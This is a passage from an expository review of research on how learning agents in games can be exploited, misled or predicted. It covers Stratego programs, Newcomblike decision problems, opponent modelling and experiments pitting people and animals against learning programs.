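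Ordinary self-play tends to go in circles in games like this. In matching pennies, if the row player shows heads too often, the column player learns to show tails, so the row player switches to tails, and so on. DeepNash uses a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics, which adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The adjusted payoff is

payoff − η × log(π(a) / ref(a)) + η × log(π′(b) / ref′(b))

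where π and ref are the player's current and reference probabilities for its own action a, π′ and ref′ are the opponent's for action b, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The last term credits the player with the opponent's penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum. With this change, the two policies settle at a single point instead of circling. The method then makes that point the new reference and repeats the process.

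Perolat and colleagues demonstrate the method on matching pennies, with η = 0.2 and a reference policy in which both players show heads 99.9 percent of the time. The first round settles at 89.6 percent heads for the row player and 26.3 percent for the column player. Repeating the calculation, which doesn't require knowing the answer of 50 percent in advance, gives about 47 and 39 percent after the second round, and 48 and 50 percent after the third. An opponent could win 0.998 per game against the row player's starting policy, 0.79 after one round and about 0.05 after three.

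The proof that this method reaches an equilibrium applies only to its exact form. DeepNash approximates the method with a neural network, then removes very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. DeepMind (2022) described DeepNash's play as very hard for an opponent to exploit. Measuring how exploitable it is would require finding a best response, which Perolat and colleagues call computationally intractable in Stratego. They instead report that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website and over 97 percent of its games against other programs.

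Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, question how well the Gravon games measure exploitability. They have a rival Stratego program, but their reasons are good. Most of the strongest players had left the site by then, and the opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

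### Measuring exploitability exactly

Smaller games allow a direct test. For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that compute the exact best response in five games. One was a version of liar's dice, and the others were versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart.

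They define exploitability as what a best-responding opponent earns on average if it plays each role half the time:

exploitability = ½ × [max_x J(x, π₂) − min_y J(π₁, y)]

Here J is the first player's expected payoff, and π₁ and π₂ are the policy's strategies in the two roles. Suppose a policy for matching pennies shows heads 70 percent of the time as the row player and 50 percent as the column player. An opponent can win an expected 0.4 against the row strategy and nothing against the column strategy, so the policy's exploitability is 0.2.

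Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning methods in 7,000 training runs. None of the resulting policies used search. Four, including the one behind DeepNash, were methods that came from game theory or were designed to reach an equilibrium. The other three, including PPO, were general policy-gradient methods, which many researchers had considered unsuitable for games with hidden information.

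The policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall, and the specialised methods at best matched them. Rudolph and colleagues warn that they tested only five games, four of them similar, and that the specialised methods might do better with longer training or other settings. They also gave the policy-gradient methods a larger reward for staying random than is usual in single-agent problems, and suggest that earlier studies may have underestimated these methods by setting this reward too low.

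This is the strongest evidence that a model-free policy can be hard to exploit without planning, because the best response is exact, so no attacker could do better. KataGo's record shows that an agent can beat strong players and still be exploitable.

### Larger games and search at play time

In larger games, the evidence still comes mainly from matches against people. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train a policy for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players can't see most of the map. They left one frozen version on the public ladder for two months, where it ranked first in all ten weekly standings and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The first player had 256 games to find a weakness but won only about a quarter of them. But hundreds of games are far fewer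 than the millions of time steps that the robots' attackers trained for.

Straka and colleagues deployed an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training rounds. They think this helps the policy retain its responses to opponents that no longer appear in self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo has a gap against such opponents. The averaged version was consistently stronger, but Straka and colleagues did not test whether it was harder to exploit.

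Ataraxos, the Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues, combines model-free training with search during the game. It first learns a policy by self-play, with a reward for random play that gradually shrinks. They found that shrinking this reward too quickly made the policy much less random and often easy to exploit. A separate network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces.

Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces and plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 turns, using its own policy for both sides. It then shifts its probabilities toward the moves that did best and draws its move at random according to the new probabilities. One penalty keeps these probabilities close to the original policy, and another keeps its play from becoming too predictable.

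Sokota and colleagues measured how these choices affected Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 percent.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search without the penalty for random play falling away | 2,174 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the original policy | 1,733 |

Search without the penalty that keeps it close to the original policy made the program play far worse than it did with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then overfits to how its own network plays, and other opponents play differently. Planning can therefore weaken an agent when it relies on a wrong prediction of how the opponent will play.

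Ataraxos used full search in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He knew it would not adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games, and received extra money for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4.

In Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the game, Niemeijer lost to the policy without search by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. He then lost to the version with search by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although he had already spent 50 games learning its style and starting arrangements. The difference between the two series is small enough that chance could explain much of it, but it agrees with the Elo ratings.

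### Training objective, search and randomness

Randomness is essential in Stratego and matching pennies, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. In Go, players take turns and see the whole board, so an optimal player could choose every move without randomness. KataGo loses because it misjudges rings, and it would still misjudge them if it chose at random among the moves it considers good. The simulated robots chose their actions at random and still lost to attackers that had learned to respond to their probabilities. Random play protects a policy only if its probabilities are close to optimal.

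Search improved KataGo, AlphaZero and Ataraxos, the three networks that researchers tested with and without it. They tested the two Go programs, KataGo and AlphaZero, against trained attackers, so those results are direct evidence of how exploitable the programs are. The ratings and matches for Ataraxos measure strength, and a stronger player is not always harder to exploit. For example, KataGo defeats professionals but loses to a trained attacker that amateurs can beat.

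The effect of the training objective is harder to isolate. KataGo's self-play also aims at optimal play, and Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play reach an equilibrium. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so training visits almost none of them, and an attacker can look for the ones it missed. Rudolph and colleagues' games are small enough for training to cover much more of what an opponent might do. Stratego's game tree is much larger than Go's, so DeepNash could also have blind spots despite its equilibrium objective.

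Training for equilibrium also tends to produce random play, so a comparison between DeepNash and KataGo would not separate the two causes even if the programs played the same game. A cleaner test would use one trained Stratego network, with search on or off, and with moves either sampled or fixed to the most likely one. Researchers could then give an attacker the same amount of training against each version. Sokota and colleagues have released their Stratego code, which would make this experiment easier.

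All these games are zero-sum, so even a better opponent cannot push the expected payoff of a policy with zero exploitability below the game's equilibrium value. A frozen pricing program has no such guarantee, even if it plays an equilibrium strategy.

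## Exploiting an agent by predicting it or by misleading its predictions

Some opponents respond to what they expect an agent to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driverless car that can drive carefully or aggressively. Suppose its makers pick a style at random each morning and compare the results. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably gets better results because it causes fewer accidents. But once many careful driverless cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting in front of them. The experiment could not have revealed this problem, because it tested each style among drivers who didn't know how the car would drive. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying real driverless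 cars in this way.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the state and the action. Bell and colleagues define a "Newcomblike decision process", in which the reward and the next state can also depend directly on the agent's policy. The reward for action a in state s under policy π is R(s, a, π). Other agents might not respond rationally to the policy, as often happens in traffic.

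The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Bell and colleagues' version, an agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that contains 5. A predictor puts 10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. It knows the probability of each choice but not which one the agent will randomly draw, so if the agent takes the closed box alone with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p.

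The closed box alone is therefore worth 10p on average, and both boxes are worth 10p + 5. Taking both is worth 5 more whatever p is, so a Q-learner comes to take both. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty, and the learner earns 5, whereas an agent that always took only the closed box would earn 10. Bell and colleagues compare taking both boxes to driving in a way that lets others cut in without risk to themselves.

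### What a value-based learner can settle on

A policy is "strongly ratifiable" if every action it ever takes has the highest expected value, given that the agent is following that policy. The term comes from philosophers who hold that a decision is rational only if the chosen act still looks best after you have decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

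Bell and colleagues prove that if a model-free agent's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable policy in the states the agent keeps visiting. They assume that in the long run the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Q-learning meets the second assumption if it never stops exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and outcomes change smoothly with the policy. The result holds because if some other action were better under the final policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the agent would move away from that policy.

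If the agent stops exploring, its estimates for actions it no longer tries may be wrong. The policy it settles on then only has to be "weakly ratifiable", meaning that all the actions it does take are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including taking only the closed box. An agent that stopped exploring early could therefore end up with this better policy by luck.

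Some optimal policies fail even the weaker test. In one of the paper's examples, the first of two actions is always worth 1 more than the second, but both are worth less the further the agent's probabilities are from an even split. The best policy takes the first action 50.5 percent of the time. A value-based learner cannot converge to this policy, because it would learn that the first action is worth more and take it more often.

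A ratifiable policy can also be poor even when better ratifiable policies exist. Suppose an agent plays against a copy of itself. Both earn 2 if they choose A, both earn 1 if they choose B, and they earn nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, since A earns nothing against a copy that always chooses B. Choosing A a third of the time is also ratifiable, and it earns only 2/3 on average.

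### When randomising helps

In another puzzle, Death in Damascus, Death will come for you tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and you survive only if you are in the other city. Surviving is worth 10. Death knows the probability p that you will stay in Damascus, and he goes there with the same probability.

| Chance of staying in Damascus | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo | Average for the policy |
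|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An even split is both the best policy and the only strongly ratifiable one. An ε-greedy learner cannot settle on an even split because it always gives one city most of the probability. Whenever it favours Damascus, Aleppo becomes the better choice, and vice versa. With a 10 percent chance of going to the less favoured city, it averages 1.8, and as its exploration fades, its average falls close to 0. It could spend half its days in each city and still earn almost nothing, because Death responds to its current probabilities, not its long-run record.

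A softmax learner can do better because its probabilities change gradually with its estimates. Bell and colleagues tested this on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which is again the only strongly ratifiable policy. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, softmax learners reliably reached this policy if the temperature τ fell slowly enough.

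This doesn't work in every environment. The paper by Bell and colleagues describes a problem with three actions in which only an even split is ratifiable, but a softmax learner that comes near an even split tends to move away from it. The paper proves that such a learner almost surely never settles. The same may be true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, if a loss scores −10 and a win scores 1. In simulations, ε-greedy learners kept switching their favourite action, and stayed with each one for longer and longer. The paper doesn't prove that the switching continues forever.

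Randomising therefore helps against a predictor that wants to match or avoid the agent's action, if the predictor cannot foresee the random draw. In a zero-sum game against an opponent that sees the policy and best-responds to it, a policy is ratifiable only if it guarantees the minimax value. A value-based learner that converges in such a game has zero exploitability. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor rewards an agent for reliably taking one box, so randomising lowers the agent's average payoff. That payoff is 5 + 5p, where p is the probability of taking one box, so it falls by 0.5 for every 10 percent of the time that the agent takes both boxes.

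### Predicting the predictor

A predictor that learns from the agent's past moves can be predictable too. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) tests this in a game much like Death in Damascus. An agent chooses between two boxes, one holding +50 and the other −50. Its adversary keeps a running estimate of how often the agent has recently chosen each box, and puts the +50 in the one chosen less often.

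Gallego and colleagues compared three agents over 5,000 rounds. An ordinary Q-learner ended up earning about −20 per round. A "level-1" agent, which counts the adversary's recent moves and responds to them, earned about 0. A "level-2" agent, which assumes the adversary is itself a level-1 agent, predicts its next move and responds to that, earned about 40. The adversary was not actually a level-1 Q-learner, but the assumption was accurate enough to work.

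The Q-learner lost to an adversary that only kept a simple record of the Q-learner's moves. A more sophisticated agent beat this adversary by exploiting its reliance on that record. Any agent that plans around a record of another agent's behaviour has the same weakness.

### Teaching a false model

An opponent can deliberately create a misleading record of its moves. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) describes a method that plays an equilibrium strategy for a fixed number of rounds while counting the opponent's moves, then best-responds to the observed frequencies and keeps updating them. In two-player limit Texas hold'em poker, this method earned much more against weak players than equilibrium play throughout. Ganzfried warns that a strong or deceptive opponent can exploit the method.

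In matching pennies, an opponent can mislead an agent's predictions and then exploit them. Suppose the agent wins when the coins match and shows heads half the time for the first 100 rounds. The opponent shows heads in all 100 rounds and loses nothing on average, because every strategy earns 0 against an even split. The agent concludes that the opponent always shows heads and starts showing heads itself. The opponent then switches to tails and wins each of the next 100 rounds, until the agent has counted as many tails as heads. After that, the opponent can predict the agent's next move by keeping the same counts.

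*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) calls this the problem of being taught and exploited, and credits it to Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007). In other games the opponent has to play badly during the teaching phase, so deception is worthwhile only if the opponent later gains more than it lost while teaching.

An agent that best-responds to the frequencies of its opponent's past actions has an opponent model, but it makes the same choices as follow the leader, which has no such model. The choices match because the action that does best against those frequencies is also the one that would have earned the most so far. The manipulation in the three-column game, in which the opponent played Top for half the game and then Bottom, therefore also works on the agent with the model.

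The deceiver may not even need to know the payoffs. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) gives a method for games in which every action loses to some other action. The player sees only the opponent's moves. In rock-paper-scissors, it could play rock once, then paper three times, then scissors nine times. Each new action outweighs all the earlier ones in the opponent's record of past play, so the opponent's next move reveals what beats that action. The player then uses what it has learned about the game to predict the opponent's moves. The number of rounds it fails to win grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds played.

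Counting frequencies can also make an agent miss an opportunity. Ganzfried considers an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors in a fixed rotation. The frequencies match those of random play, so a modelling agent might stay with its equilibrium strategy and earn 0, even though it could predict every move and earn 1 each time.

Ganzfried proposes that an agent leave equilibrium play only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that its opponent is playing the equilibrium strategy. The test checks both how often the opponent makes each move and whether the order of moves looks random. On records of 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, it rejected random play for 195, including 168 who failed only on the order of their moves. The test should stop an agent from reacting to noise, but it doesn't protect the agent from the deceiver in the matching pennies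 example, because a hundred heads in a row fail any test of randomness and the agent would then best-respond.

### Misjudging how the opponent reasons

An agent can also model its opponent's reasoning incorrectly. Gallego and colleagues built a level-3 agent, which assumes that its opponent is at level 2. It exploited a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a simpler level-1 opponent. The agent predicted the wrong moves because it assumed one more step of reasoning than the level-1 opponent used.

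To repair this, they gave the agent a model of each kind of opponent. The agent weighted each model by how many of the opponent's moves that model had predicted correctly. It soon put most of the weight on the right model and earned positive rewards. But these counts never fade, so an opponent might deceive this agent too by behaving like a level-1 player for 1,000 rounds and then changing its method. The agent might need to see almost as many rounds of the new behaviour to overturn the old count.

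An expanded version of the paper includes more recent opponents. In its game of Chicken, an agent that swerves alone loses 2, one that drives straight alone gains 1, and each loses 4 if they crash. One opponent, a standard learning method for games with several learners called WoLF-PHC, drove straight and got a level-1 agent to swerve. A level-2 agent anticipated how WoLF-PHC would adapt, drove straight, and got WoLF-PHC to swerve.

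The level-2 agent did badly against LOQA, an opponent-shaping method that models its opponent as a softmax Q-learner. LOQA committed to driving straight. The ordinary Q-learner and the level-1 agent both swerved and lost 2 per round. The level-2 agent kept expecting LOQA to swerve, so the two crashed repeatedly and lost 4 each time. An agent that averaged over several models inferred that LOQA was committed and swerved. The ordinary Q-learner, which has no opponent model, did as well here as the best of the agents that had one.

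Modelling opponents can also make an agent easier to exploit. Gallego and colleagues had their averaging agent play matching pennies against three kinds of opponent. It won 0.45 per round from a fixed policy and 0.42 from a simple learner, but 0.86 from a learner that reasoned about its opponent. A rival modelling method won only 0.14 from the reasoning learner, so not every opponent could exploit it easily. A Q-learner without an opponent model exploited none of the three.

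### Limiting the cost of a wrong model

An agent can act on a model and still limit what it loses if the model is false. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, began by measuring how much an agent can lose when its model is wrong. They built models of seven poker programs, typically from five million observed hands each, and computed a best response to each model in a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em. They then played each response in the full game against the program it was designed to beat and against the other programs. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player that folds every hand loses 750.

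The best responses did very well against their targets but mostly lost to other programs. The program A60 was so weak that its best response won 2,170 from it, but every best response designed for a different program lost to A60. Two of the programs differed only in how long their developers had run the same calculation, yet the best response to the first won 30 percent less from the second than the response designed for the second did.

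Johanson and colleagues proposed the "restricted Nash response" as a compromise. They assume that the opponent follows the model with probability p and can otherwise play any strategy, then find an equilibrium of this modified game. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

For example, suppose the agent's model in matching pennies is that the opponent shows heads 70 percent of the time. If the model covers a share p of the opponent's play, the rest could be all tails, and the total share of heads would then be only 0.7p. If p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent, heads is still more likely than tails in that case, so the agent should always show heads. If p is lower, the agent should show each side with equal probability. In poker, which has far more decisions, the strategy changes more gradually with p.

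The paper proves that, for any p above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. In the poker experiments, Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each response's exploitability was close to 100 in the simplified game. The averages below cover all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

| Target | Best response: against target | Best response: average | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average |
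|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The restricted responses gave up much of the gain against very weak programs but lost little to any opponent. Two of the four in the table averaged less than the near-equilibrium program, which averaged 56 against the same opponents. The advantage of restricted responses was clearer when Johanson and colleagues let a player switch among four of them according to results. That player won more against two programs that nobody had modelled than the near-equilibrium program did. A player that switched among four best responses did poorly against both.

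A stricter approach allows no expected loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows which departures from equilibrium play keep this guarantee in repeated games.

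An agent can safely depart from equilibrium play if it risks only what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes. If a poker opponent folds 100 hands in a row, those mistakes are worth about 75 small bets, and the agent can risk that much on a guess about what the opponent will do next. If the opponent was folding to deceive the agent, it can at most win back what it lost by folding. The agent must not count money it won by luck, because risking that would bring its expected total below the value of the game. In matching pennies, an equilibrium player gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes, so the agent has nothing it can safely risk and must keep playing heads and tails with equal probability. An opponent who plays heads 100 times to mislead the agent therefore gains nothing.

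This guarantee requires the agent to know an equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible in large games. Jeary and Turrini extend the approach to strategies that are only close to an equilibrium. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* proposes a looser standard, under which an attempt to exploit an opponent should not make the agent more exploitable than it already was. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* presents a method that maintains a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's real one. The method earns more than the minimax payoff with high probability, and exploits the opponent once it has seen enough moves.

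In general-sum games, the minimax payoff may be much less than an agent could get by cooperating, and an opponent might profit from an agent that adapts to it. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm that looks for the best way to play against each of several classes of opponent. If it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome. The aim is to leave opponents no incentive to hold the agent below its fair payoff.

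### What planning adds and what it removes

Planning does not protect an agent from being predicted. A planner that models the closed box's contents as fixed will take both boxes, as the Q-learner does. To do better, it must model how the predictor responds to its policy, so it can compare the 10 it would earn as a reliable one-boxer with the 5 it would earn otherwise. A model-free agent could make the same comparison if it learned a value for each policy instead of each action. Bell and colleagues mention early work on learning such values with neural networks and say it is not yet clear how practical this is.

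A good opponent model removes the Q-learner's weakness against an adversary that tracks its habits, as the level-2 agent's 40 per round shows. It also lets the agent recognise an opponent that might back down, which a planner needs to do to resist extortion.

However, a planner can also make mistakes that a simple reward learner would not. Suppose a poker player folds to every small bluff for 100 hands. A planner may infer that a very large bluff would work as well, and try one for the first time just when the player has a strong hand. A Q-learner that had never made such a bluff would have no record of it succeeding, so the player would have to let it win a few large bluffs before it came to rely on them. Misleading the planner can therefore cost the player less money, because the player only has to fold to small bluffs.

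A planner can also keep making a mistake despite getting low rewards for it. The level-2 agent kept crashing into LOQA because its model still predicted that LOQA would swerve, whereas a Q-learner's value estimate for driving straight falls with every crash. The same persistence would help against an opponent that was about to give in. Whether it helps depends on whether, and how quickly, the agent revises its model of the opponent when its predictions fail.

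## Experiments with people and animals

Most of the opponents so far knew how their target learned or could practise against copies of it. People who meet an unfamiliar learning program have neither advantage, but they can look ahead. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) tested how much looking ahead helps them. This experiment prompted the later work on unbeatable imitation.

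### People against five learning programs

A person and a program each ran a firm that sold the same product, and chose how much to produce in each of 40 rounds. The more they produced together, the lower the price:

profit = (108 − own quantity − other firm's quantity) × own quantity

If the two firms together produced more than 109 units, the price was zero and each firm lost 1 per unit. In equilibrium, both firms produce 36 and earn 1,296. If one firm commits to producing 54, a best-responding rival produces 27. The first firm then earns 1,458 and the rival earns 729.

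Of the 681 people who took part, 631 played online, where the only reward was a place on a high-score list. The other 50 played in a laboratory and earned about €10 each. Participants knew they faced a program with a fixed algorithm, but not which one. The table shows average quantities for the main online group and which programs the 100 most successful players in the whole experiment had faced.

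| Program | How it chooses | People's quantity | Program's quantity | Top 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the person's last quantity | 52.0 | 27.8 | 21 |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to the person's whole record | 46.1 | 31.9 | 0 |
| Trial and error | Keeps moving in one direction while its profit rises | 49.0 | 32.1 | 27 |
| Reinforcement learning | Favours quantities that have earned it profit | 47.5 | 35.7 | 52 |
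| Imitation | Copies whichever firm earned more | 46.4 | 48.4 | 0 |

People earned more than every program except the imitator. Best response and fictitious play act on a belief about what the person will do, while trial and error and reinforcement learning use only their own results. Neither type was clearly safer. Fictitious play earned more than any other program, over 1,000 per round, because a person had to overproduce patiently before its long record shifted. Best response bases its belief on only the last round, and people got ahead of it almost at once.

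The average newcomer earned less against the reinforcement learner than against either of the belief-based programs, but nine of the ten best results also came against it. Dürsch and colleagues attribute these largely to luck. The program started with a score of 78 for each of its 110 possible quantities, and chose each quantity with probability proportional to its score. A profit of 1,000 added 1,000 to the score of the quantity it had just chosen and smaller amounts to the scores of neighbouring quantities, for a total of 6,000. One such round at the start would raise from 10 to 47 percent the chance that its next choice was within five units of the last one. It could therefore get stuck early on a poor quantity that still made some profit. The most successful player faced a program that was stuck at around 10 units, and earned an average of 2,117. A Q-learner keeps a running average instead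 of a total, so it may not get stuck in the same way.

One player manipulated the best-response program by repeating a cycle of four quantities. The description of the cycle below leaves out the small random errors that the experimenters added to the program's choices.

| Person produces | Program produces | Person earns | Program earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
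| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The player floods the market, which drives the program out in the next round, and then collects large profits while the program returns. This earns the player an average of 1,520 per round, more than the Stackelberg value of 1,458 and 2 less than the best possible cycle. The player commented "tried to trick him" on one game and "tricked him" on another.

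Few players were this inventive, but many steered the programs. Dürsch and colleagues simulated an opponent that knew exactly what a program would do next and played the best reply, but ignored the effect on later rounds. People who had played before earned more than this opponent did against programs that used best response, trial and error, or reinforcement learning. They couldn't have predicted the programs' next moves better than the simulated opponent, so they must have gained by influencing later ones. Against fictitious play, they did worse than the simulated opponent.

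Against the imitator, people earned less than half of what they earned against best response, fictitious play or trial and error. The imitator's profits were also low, because both firms produced far more than the equilibrium quantity. Some people learned to avoid this by starting with low quantities for the imitator to copy. Only 1 percent of first-time players did so, compared with 16 percent of repeat players.

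This is direct evidence about artificial learners, though very simple ones. None of the five programs planned more than one round ahead, so the experiment can't show whether planning would have helped them. The experiment may also overstate how hard people would push when money is at stake, since those who played for money produced about 42 units on average and those who played online produced about 49. But people seem to treat programs more harshly than they treat each other. People in this experiment produced 33 percent more than the equilibrium quantity against the programs, whereas people in a similar experiment with human opponents produced 9 percent less.

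### Adversaries trained on models of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to steer people's choices and used the same method on Q-learners.

In the first task, a person repeatedly chose one of two squares and earned a cent whenever the chosen square held a reward. An adversary placed the rewards before each choice. It scored when the person picked one of the squares, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session.

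Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a recurrent network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played without the adversary. They then used a model-free method to train the adversary against this network. When the adversary played 157 new people, the network tracked each person's choices, and the adversary used the network's internal state to place the rewards. People chose the target square 70 percent of the time. An adversary trained in the same way on the choices of 1,000 simulated Q-learners got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time. The researchers had not given this adversary any description of the kind of learner it faced.

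The adversaries hid rewards from people. Once a person had settled on the target square, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while the person was choosing the target. When a person tended to go back to the target after trying the other square and finding nothing, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after the person had tried it.

Each adversary's success depended on how its opponent learned. The adversary trained for people got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2 percent of the time. The one trained for Q-learners got the network that imitated people to choose it 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the adversary trained on that network. Similarly, the best responses that Johanson and colleagues computed against particular poker programs mostly lost to other programs.

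People saw two squares and no sign of the adversary, so they had little reason to think about anyone's motives. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that foresight offers people almost no protection. It is closer to Jun and colleagues' attack on a program's rewards than to a game between two players.

A second task did involve another player. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send some to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible as the trustee, played 209 people. It returned a lot at first to build trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments. An adversary can also steer people toward fairer outcomes. One trained to equalize the two players' totals narrowed the gap between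 them in games with 155 people.

An adversary can do some harm even without observing its target's responses. In a third task, people had to press a key for most of 350 symbols but not press it for a rare one. They made 11.7 errors on average when such an adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

### Animals against a program that predicts them

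In matching pennies, an agent that learns from reward can make its next move predictable. *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game* (Lee, Conroy and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which monkeys played the game against a computer by looking at one of two targets. A monkey received a reward when it chose the same target as the computer.

*Neural correlates of economic game playing* reviews how the monkeys responded to the computer's three strategies. When the computer chose at random, any way of playing won half the time, and the monkeys favoured one target. When it looked for a bias in their choices, they began to choose the two targets about equally often, but they still tended to repeat a choice that had won and to switch after a loss. This habit weakened when the computer looked for it too. *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural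 Data in Iterated Games* lists about 156,000 rounds against the second strategy and 113,000 against the third, all from three monkeys.

A player that always stays after a win and switches after a loss copies the computer's last choice. A computer that knew this could switch targets every time and never lose. The monkeys followed the habit only loosely, but *Cortical mechanisms for reinforcement learning in competitive games* (Seo and Lee, 2008) reports that a simple reinforcement learning algorithm accounted well for their departures from optimal play. Monkeys can also go beyond reward learning. According to the Yale Daily News, monkeys in a later experiment raised their payoffs by countering the strategy of a computer that was exploiting how they learned.

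In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014), rats chose between two holes in a wall while a simulated competitor determined which one would give a reward. The rats used the history of play to predict and counter weaker competitors. When they faced one they could not beat this way, they started choosing almost at random and stopped using past outcomes to guide their choices.

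The competitor that caused this was probably stronger than any opponent the monkeys had faced. *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* used the same program as the monkeys' third opponent, and identifies that program as the first of the rats' competitors.

The rats did protect themselves by giving up prediction, because choosing evenly at random wins half the rounds on average whatever the competitor does. An opponent also cannot steer a rat by controlling outcomes while those outcomes have no effect on its choices. However, a rat choosing at random cannot average more than half the wins even against a weak competitor. It therefore helps to be able to switch between prediction and random choice, which requires noticing when prediction has stopped working.

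This protection doesn't extend to every kind of game. If the target in Christiano's example chose at random whether to pay, it would lose an average of $125 per demand, compared with $100 if it always paid. The extorter would lose $200 per demand, but this helps the target only if the extorter then gives up.

People also switch between predicting their opponent and choosing randomly, but not always at the right time. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (Kikumoto and Mayr, 2019), people played a version of matching pennies against simulated opponents. Each opponent switched between its two options at a fixed rate, from 20 to 80 percent of rounds, regardless of what the person did. After a win, people adjusted their play to the opponent's rate. After a loss, their choices were much closer to random, and giving them a second to choose instead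 of 0.3 seconds made no difference.

Choosing at random after a loss was a mistake against these opponents. Suppose a player who wins by matching has just lost to an opponent that switches 80 percent of the time. Repeating the same choice would win the next round 80 percent of the time, while choosing at random would win only 50 percent. Random choice makes more sense against an opponent that is trying to predict the player, because a loss may be a sign that the opponent has succeeded.

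An agent that chooses at random may still track its rewards. *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games* reports that when animals chose this way, the cortex still responded strongly to each reward, but these responses no longer predicted the next choice. A designer could build a similar switch to random choice into a program. The animal experiments don't show whether a program trained only on reward would develop one, although Bell and colleagues' softmax learners learned to randomise against an opponent that predicted them.

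### People who refuse extortion

People did not respond to extortion by choosing at random. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students play 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Two programs were extorters: the strong one used Press and Dyson's strategy of gaining three times as much as the other player, and the mild one aimed for one and a half times as much. The two generous programs also rewarded cooperation but let the student come out ahead.

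| Program | Cooperates after both cooperated | After only the student defected | After only the program defected | After both defected | Program's average per round |
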